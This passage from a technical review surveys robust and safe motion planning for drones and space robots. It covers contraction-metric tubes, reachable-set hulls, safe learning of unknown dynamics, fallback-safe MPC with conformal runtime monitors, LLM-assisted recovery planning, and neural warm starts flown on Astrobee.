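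For a drone moving in three dimensions, the same wind limit gave a tube with a radius of about 8.8 centimeters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 3D model treats rotation rates as inputs, leaving them to a faster controller, and the search for its metric put extra weight on position errors.

Singh and colleagues then tested how tight the 3D bound was. They generated 100 trajectories and simulated each under 24 wind patterns, at nine strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s². The largest squared distance under the metric came within 1.56 to 30 percent of its theoretical limit. At every strength, it exceeded the limit for a wind 0.05 m/s² weaker, so a noticeably smaller bound would have been false. Position errors alone fell further below their limit, since the worst combined error need not occur mainly in position.

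The hardware tests used a small quadrotor in a laboratory with gates, poles and a box. Cameras measured the quadrotor's position. Air drag, which the model leaves out, served as the disturbance. Singh and colleagues estimated it from two calibration flights and predicted a maximum of 0.59 m/s² at the planned top speed of 1.9 m/s. Scaling the tube to this value gave a radius of 52 centimeters, and the planner added another 27 for the quadrotor's body. The team then flew the same path three times at increasing speed.

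| Lap | Top speed (m/s) | Predicted peak drag (m/s²) | Position bound (cm) | Root-mean-square error (cm) | Largest error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 0.59 | 52 | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 0.78 | 68 | 14.5 | 30.2 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 1.15 | 101 | 16.2 | 38.9 |

The drone never hit anything, although only the first lap had a guarantee. At the higher speeds, the theoretical tubes overlapped the obstacles, but the drone avoided collisions because its actual errors stayed below the 52 centimeters that the planner had kept clear. The largest position error on the first lap was about half the bound, while the largest distance under the metric was about 82 percent of its limit, so much of the apparent slack comes from converting a combined error into meters.

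To save computing time during the flights, the onboard controller replaced the geodesic used in the theory with a straight line. When Singh and colleagues repeated their simulations with this shortcut, the drone exceeded the theoretical limit on the metric for about 7 seconds in 40.7 hours, though its position error never exceeded the corresponding bound. The flights did not test replanning, because the drone followed a trajectory calculated beforehand.

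### Designing the controller for the disturbance

A 52-centimeter margin is a lot to give up indoors. The tube is wider than necessary partly because the CCM method first finds a metric for a drone in still air and only then works out how far wind could push the drone off course. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics*, which Pavone worked on with Pan Zhao and colleagues at the University of Illinois, includes the disturbance from the start. Its robust CCMs come from a joint search for a metric and a feedback law that minimize the ratio of the largest deviation to the largest disturbance. The designer can choose which deviations count, for instance only those in position.

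Zhao and his coauthors proved that, under certain conditions, the new tube is no larger than the old one, though not necessarily smaller. This is because any metric and feedback law from the earlier method, after rescaling, also satisfy the new method's conditions with the same tube size. The proof applies to a slightly modified version of the earlier method and requires, roughly, that the old metric stay constant along the directions in which inputs and disturbances push the state.

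Robust CCMs shortened planned trips in simulation. For the planar drone in wind of up to 1 m/s², ten times the earlier limit, the trip through a group of obstacles took 18.0 seconds with the CCM tube, 11.8 with a robust CCM, and 10.1 with a robust CCM that focused on position. The position-focused version had wider tubes for speed and rotation, which the planner ignored in this test. In three dimensions, the robust method reduced the tube radius from 0.58 to 0.32 meters and the travel time from 13.92 to 9.68 seconds.

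The 3D result does not follow from the theorem, because the drone's equations violate the condition on the metric. Sum-of-squares optimization also proved too slow and unreliable here, so Zhao and his coauthors checked the inequalities on a grid of states. This leaves the states between grid points unchecked unless a further argument covers them. Finding one geodesic also took 20 to 30 milliseconds in the planar simulations, too slow for the 250 updates a second at which the simulated 3D controller ran.

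### Reachable sets for a particular plan

A tube that fits every trajectory has to be wide enough for the worst one. The alternative is to calculate which states the robot could reach while following one specific plan. The disturbance has infinitely many possible histories, but Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) proved in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* that simulating a much smaller family of trajectories is enough to find the convex hull of the reachable set, the smallest convex set that contains it.

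Any extreme point of the hull is the farthest state the disturbance can reach in some direction. Optimal control theory describes how the disturbance gets there. At every moment it pushes as hard as it can in a direction set by an auxiliary vector, which evolves according to its own differential equation. Earlier methods fixed the direction of this vector at the end of the trajectory and had to solve a difficult problem to find its starting value. Lew and colleagues instead fix its direction at the start and simulate forward. Trying every starting direction $d^0$ on the unit sphere $S^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of states, produces all the extreme points:

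$$H(\mathcal{X}_t) = H\big(\{x_{d^0}(t) : d^0 \in S^{n-1}\}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the reachable set at time $t$, $H$ denotes the convex hull, and $x_{d^0}$ is the trajectory for the starting direction $d^0$. For example, if only a disturbance moves a point in the plane, at a speed of at most $r$, the auxiliary vector keeps its direction and each trajectory is a straight line. The endpoints form a circle of radius $rt$, and their hull is the disc inside it.

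The theorem assumes smooth dynamics, a disturbance that enters the equations linearly and can affect every state independently, and a disturbance set with a smoothly curved boundary, such as a ball or an ellipsoid. Box-shaped disturbance sets and systems with fewer disturbances than states require an approximation, which the designer can make as close as desired.

A computer can try only finitely many directions, so the calculated hull is slightly too small. Lew and colleagues bound the error by a constant times the square of the spacing between directions, and enlarging the hull by this bound restores the guarantee. But the number of directions needed for a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

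In a two-dimensional system controlled by a neural network, the method was orders of magnitude more accurate than simulating random disturbances, which rarely push consistently in the worst direction. An existing formal verification tool greatly overestimated the reachable set.

Lew and colleagues then built the method into a robust MPC controller for turning a simulated spacecraft. The controller had to limit the spin rates and control torques while an unknown torque disturbed the spacecraft. One estimate of the reachable sets took 350 microseconds, compared with 150 for random sampling and 35 for a standard method that linearizes the model and bounds the error. The slower estimate was more useful because random sampling greatly underestimated the set, while the linearized method was so cautious that it would have flagged an acceptable plan as a possible violation. With 50 directions, the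 controller replanned about 20 times a second. In 100 simulated runs it met every constraint and always found a plan, though Lew and colleagues do not prove that it will always find one.

The spacecraft suits the method well because only the three spin rates enter the reachability calculation. A convex hull can include large regions that the system cannot reach, for instance when the true reachable set is banana-shaped. Lew and colleagues suggest dividing the starting directions into groups and calculating a separate hull for each, though this takes more computing time.

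### Where the disturbance bound comes from

All of these methods need a disturbance bound as input. In *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025), Benders, Köhler and colleagues at universities in Delft, Zürich and Prague try to obtain it from recorded flights. They describe the margins of over half a meter in the Stanford flights as heuristic. That is not quite fair, since the 52-centimeter margin came from the contraction bound, but the drag estimate behind it rested on a simple model fitted to two flights.

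Their procedure begins with an ordinary MPC controller that flies circles and figure eights while a computer records the inputs and noisy measurements. An optimizer then looks for the disturbances and measurement errors that best explain the recording, and a box around these estimates becomes the assumed bound. A semidefinite program uses it to calculate a contraction metric and a feedback law. Finally, an MPC controller plans with a tube whose size $s$ follows

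$$\dot{s} = -\rho s + \bar{w}^{\mathrm{o}},$$

the same form as the inequality of Singh and colleagues, with $\rho$ as the contraction rate and $\bar{w}^{\mathrm{o}}$ as the effect of the disturbance. A second, constant margin covers errors in the estimated state, which the Stanford method had assumed to be exact. Benders and colleagues also use a metric that is the same at every state. The tube may be wider as a result, but every geodesic is then a straight line, so the shortcut from the Stanford flights becomes exact.

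The procedure took less than two hours for a simulated quadrotor, which then flew around an obstacle and stayed inside its tube. Two steps still depended on information from outside the recording. Either disturbances or measurement noise can often explain the same data, so Benders and colleagues assumed known limits on the noise, for example from a sensor's data sheet. The semidefinite program also produced margins that were far too cautious, so the team replaced them with smaller ones calibrated on simulated flights. For the margin on state errors, this calibration used the drone's true state, which is known in simulation but not on a real drone. They note that a designer working with hardware would have to use the more conservative calculated value.

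## Learned models, fallback plans and space robots, 2018 to 2026

A robot unloading cargo on a space station may be unable to estimate a bag's mass until it pulls on it. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) simulated a free-flying robot whose mass, including its payload, could be anywhere from 25 to 60 kilograms. Tube controllers need a model of the robot and a bound on the model's errors. If that bound has to cover every possible mass for the whole trip, the tube may be too wide to fit through any gap. The robot can narrow the range of masses by measuring how it responds to its thrusters, but it has to move safely while its dynamics are still uncertain.

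### Models that a controller can stabilize

The usual way to learn a model is to fit recorded motion as closely as possible. In *Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics* (2018), Singh, Sindhwani and colleagues also required the learned model to have a control contraction metric, the certificate the laboratory uses to construct its tubes, so that some feedback controller can stabilize every trajectory the model generates. On a simulated planar quadrotor, this gave noticeably better planning and tracking than ordinary regression, especially with few demonstrations. The longer *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (2019), which Singh wrote with Spencer Richards and others, shows that ordinary regression can produce a model whose trajectories no controller could stabilize. Training enforces the contraction condition only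 at sampled states, and the condition applies to the learned model, so it does not guarantee that a controller can stabilize a robot that behaves differently.

### Exploring before the task

Lew and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the real robot. Their method builds on the 2018 work of Harrison, Sharma and Pavone and learns in two stages. Before deployment, a neural network trains on data from many versions of the robot, with different masses and other properties. It learns a set of features $\phi$, functions of the state and input that help to describe all these versions. Once the real robot is running, the network stays fixed and the controller adjusts only the weights $\theta$ that combine the features:

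$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + \theta^\top \phi(x_t, u_t) + \epsilon_t.$$

Here $h$ is the part of the motion that engineers already know, and $\epsilon_t$ is a bounded random disturbance. For a robot of unknown mass $m$ moving in a straight line, the thrust could be a feature, with a weight proportional to $1/m$.

Because the weights enter linearly, Bayesian linear regression can update them and also calculate how uncertain they still are. The result is an ellipsoid of plausible weights around the current estimate $\bar\theta_t$:

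$$\|\theta - \bar\theta_t\|_{\Lambda_t} \le \beta_t.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_t$ grows as informative data accumulate, which shrinks the ellipsoid. Lew and colleagues choose $\beta_t$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights stay inside the ellipsoid throughout the mission.

The planner then samples weights and disturbances, simulates the robot's motion for each sample, and takes the convex hull of the resulting states as an estimate of the reachable set. If the robot's mass is between 30 and 50 kilograms, for instance, a steady push of 0.15 newtons moves it between 15 and 25 centimeters from rest in ten seconds. Each simulation keeps the same weights throughout, which avoids the excess caution of assuming a new worst case at every step.

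At first, the controller looks for a plan whose reachable sets avoid all obstacles and end in the goal region. If it finds none, it explores. An exploration plan must avoid the obstacles too, and it must end in the safe region where the robot started. The optimizer favors plans that pass through states where the predictions are least certain, using the reward

$$\ell_{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \log\left(1 + \phi_i^\top \Lambda_{i,t}^{-1} \phi_i\right),$$

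with one term for each component of the state. This reward is the information the robot can expect to gain from one measurement. After the maneuver, the controller updates the weights and tries again to reach the goal.

Lew and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot satisfies every constraint for the whole mission, however long it lasts, and always has another exploration plan. Such a plan exists because the robot can at least stay in its safe region. If a safe route to the goal eventually becomes available, the robot also reaches the goal.

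The proof assumes a starting region in which a known controller can keep the robot, whatever its payload. It also assumes that the learned features can represent the true dynamics exactly and that the initial ellipsoid is wide enough. Engineers can test the last two assumptions on held-out data, though a finite test cannot establish an exact match. The theorem also does not guarantee that exploration will provide enough information to make the goal reachable. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a later method that gathers information at each planning step until the model reaches a chosen accuracy.

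In 250 simulated problems with high noise and δ at 0.1, the robot succeeded in 90.0 ± 3.7 percent of cases, matching the guaranteed minimum of 90 percent. A controller that treated its average estimate as correct and steered straight for the goal succeeded in 37.2 percent. When generic features replaced the learned ones, the success rate was 54.4 percent, which Lew and colleagues attribute to the generic features not representing the dynamics well enough.

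With lower noise, the success rate stayed near 93 percent whether δ was 0.1 or 0.5. The researchers suspect that most of the failures came from the sampled reachable sets, which tend to be too small. The theorem assumes exact sets, so lowering δ does not reduce this error.

The hardware tests used a 16-kilogram robot that floated on air bearings over a granite table, which imitates weightlessness in two dimensions. Each of its eight gas thrusters produced at most 0.4 newtons. In the run that Lew and colleagues describe in detail, the robot used almost no thrust in its first exploration, because its mass was uncertain and a stronger push could have carried it past its limits. The drift still showed that the table was slightly tilted. Two stronger maneuvers revealed the robot's inertia, and the robot then reached the goal without violating a constraint. A planner that used only the average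 estimate hit obstacles.

Some runs never reached the goal because noisy measurements made the model inaccurate, the optimizer found no trajectory, or the gas ran low. The robot then kept exploring inside its starting region. The proof assumes fixed dynamics, but the physical robot gets lighter as it uses up its gas.

### Canceling part of the error

Even a well-learned wind field is still a disturbance if the controller uses only its maximum strength. Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control with Matched and Unmatched Uncertainty*, therefore cancel whatever part of the learned error the inputs can counter directly. For a system with the dynamics $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + f(x_t) + v_t$, where $f$ is unknown and $v_t$ is noise, they set

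$$u_t = u_t^* - B^\dagger \hat f(x_t).$$

The second term cancels the part of the estimate $\hat f$ that the inputs can directly counteract, and robust MPC chooses $u_t^*$ to handle the rest. Suppose wind accelerates a level drone downward by 2 m/s² and sideways by 0.5 m/s², and the vertical estimate is off by at most 0.2 m/s². Extra thrust cancels the estimated downward acceleration, leaving MPC to handle up to 0.2 m/s² vertically and 0.5 m/s² sideways. The sideways part remains because the drone has to tilt before its thrust can oppose it.

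Sinha and colleagues prove that their controller is recursively feasible and stable with high probability if the features are known in advance and the uncertainty never grows. In a simple simulated system, the controller tolerated unknown forces more than twice as large as a standard adaptive method could. The standard method found no safe plan for any of their simulated drone flights.

Their planner still treats the current uncertainty as fixed for the whole horizon, although the robot will keep learning as it moves. In *Planning to Learn*, Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026) of Georgia Tech calculate in advance how much the robot is certain to learn from measurements along a plan, even with the worst noise. The planner can then narrow the later part of the tube and choose a path partly for what the robot will learn on it. In a simulation of a planar quadrotor with a limit of 50 milliseconds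 per plan, their method took a median of 5.5 milliseconds, against 188 for the method of Sinha and colleagues, partly because it used a solver built for graphics processors. The older method estimated the unknown mass parameter more accurately but used almost three times as much control effort. Srinivasan and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie drone with a wrong initial estimate of its thrust. It lost height at first, then corrected the estimate and reached its goal in 15 runs.

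### When perception fails

All these controllers assume that the robot knows its own state, but robots often rely on a neural network to estimate it from camera images. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated a taxiing aircraft that used a network trained only on images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

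A common remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm when perception looks unreliable and triggers a fallback such as landing. But a drone that lands wherever it is may come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore define a recovery set of states in which the robot can remain safe using only the sensors that still work. For a delivery drone, this could mean sitting in a field with its motors off.

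At each step, their MPC controller makes two plans. The nominal plan pursues the task, while the fallback plan leads to the recovery set without using the camera. If $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the set of states the robot could reach after $k$ steps of the fallback, the optimizer requires

$$\mathcal{R}_k \subseteq X \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq X_R,$$

where $X$ contains the permitted states and $X_R$ is the recovery set. These sets allow for every bounded disturbance and for the small perception errors that occur in normal operation.

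Both plans must begin with the same input. If the alarm sounds one step later, the robot has already taken the first step of a safe fallback and can follow the rest without replanning from a position estimate it can no longer trust. Recursive feasibility holds until the alarm, and the constraints hold afterward, as long as the alarm comes no later than the first serious perception error.

To meet this condition with high probability, Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm with conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks new observations against recorded ones. They run the robot in the new conditions while an independent source supplies its true state. For each run in which perception fails, they record a single anomaly score, which measures how unusual the images looked at the first serious error. They use only the first error because successive images in one run resemble each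 other, whereas separate runs are independent.

For example, suppose there are 49 recorded failures and the designer sets δ to 0.08. The monitor then raises an alarm unless at least 46 of the recorded scores are higher than the current one (leaving ties aside). The theorem guarantees that the robot respects its constraints throughout a run with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} - \mathrm{TV},$$

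where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of recorded failures. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much failures in deployment differ statistically from those in the calibration runs. If they do not differ, the guarantee in the example is 90 percent.

The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is poor, but a poor score causes many false alarms. The guarantee depends much more on the calibration runs. An engineer who expects rain can add failures in rain to those runs, but for an unforeseen hazard, the total variation distance (TV) between the calibration and deployment distributions is unknown and may be large enough to make the bound useless.

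Two simulations with a planar drone tested the planner on its own, using a monitor that detected every fault. In the first, the drone's vision failed as it came in to land. The fallback-safe controller climbed away, while an ordinary tube controller crashed. In the second, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down and kept a landing site on the near side available until it found a plan that could reach the far side. Another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the failure, came down on the road. Sinha and colleagues tested the calibrated alarm on the taxiing aircraft, where it achieved the promised safety with few false alarms. Calibrating the alarm took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network.

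### Recovery plans and language models

The right recovery can depend on what the robot sees. A flat roof may be a good place to land unless people are standing on it. Large language models can reason about such cases, but a drone may travel a long way while it waits for an answer.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) presents AESOP, a method that combines a fast check with a slower one. According to the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), AESOP compares the current situation with earlier experience and then uses a language model to select the best fallback. Meanwhile, the MPC controller keeps several recovery plans feasible so that the drone can carry out whichever one the model selects. The tests included quadrotor flights and simulations, and a self-driving vehicle. Keeping several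 plans feasible restricts the drone's movements more than keeping one. The method protects the drone only if the model's selection arrives before the recovery routes diverge and the selected plan is safe.

FORTRESS, the follow-up to AESOP presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), creates fallbacks during operation instead of selecting them from a prepared list. While the robot is working normally, models that process both images and text occasionally identify possible recovery goals and predict dangers. When the monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner plans a route to one of these goals that avoids areas resembling the predicted dangers. FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow reasoning models that had to answer on the spot. It also improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a real quadrotor.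 However, it treats a fallback as safe if it is not similar to a known type of failure, so it could miss a danger that the models failed to predict.

### Warm starts on the space station

Planning under constraints takes more computing power than most spacecraft carry. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used a neural network to speed up planning for Astrobee, a 30-centimeter cube-shaped robot that moves by blowing out cabin air. Like the laboratory's risk-averse planner, Astrobee's planner, GuSTO, uses sequential convex programming, which improves on a first guess. That guess is usually a straight line, known as a cold start. The network replaces it with a warm start, a guess that should be close to the answer.

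The network receives 20 numbers, which describe the start, the goal and one obstacle. It returns 76 coefficients, enough to describe each of 13 state variables and 6 control inputs as a cubic function of time. Banerjee and colleagues trained it on about 13,000 trajectories that GuSTO had computed.

On February 13, 2025, Astrobee spent four hours flying in the station's Japanese module. It flew each trajectory once from a cold start and once from a warm start, 18 in all. The obstacles were virtual, so a planning error could not cause a collision with one. The averages below are solver times.

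| Trajectory | Iterations, cold | Iterations, warm | Seconds, cold | Seconds, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 2,096 | 2,357 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| With rotation | 634 | 254 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

The network helped on hard problems that resembled its training data. It added little for translation alone, which is a convex problem where a straight line is already a good initial guess. When the obstacles were unfamiliar, the network often produced a path straight through them, which the solver then had to correct.

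A bad starting guess slows GuSTO, but the solver still enforces the equations of motion, the limits on speed and thrust, and the distance from obstacles. This protection depends on the solver finishing, and the load on Astrobee's processor varied so much that the team had to adjust the iteration limits and tolerances. The optimization also has no tube or other allowance for disturbances. When Astrobee flew through areas with few visual landmarks, its position estimate could drift even though the plan was sound.

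Banerjee and colleagues write that both starts led to the same trajectory at nearly the same cost, but their averages do not fully support this. The warm start reduced the average cost from 0.57 to 0.39 with familiar obstacles and raised it from 0.58 to 0.65 with unfamiliar ones. GuSTO finds only a local optimum, so the initial guess may sometimes have determined which one it reached. For future flights, Banerjee and colleagues suggest a detector that switches the planner back to a cold start in unfamiliar situations.
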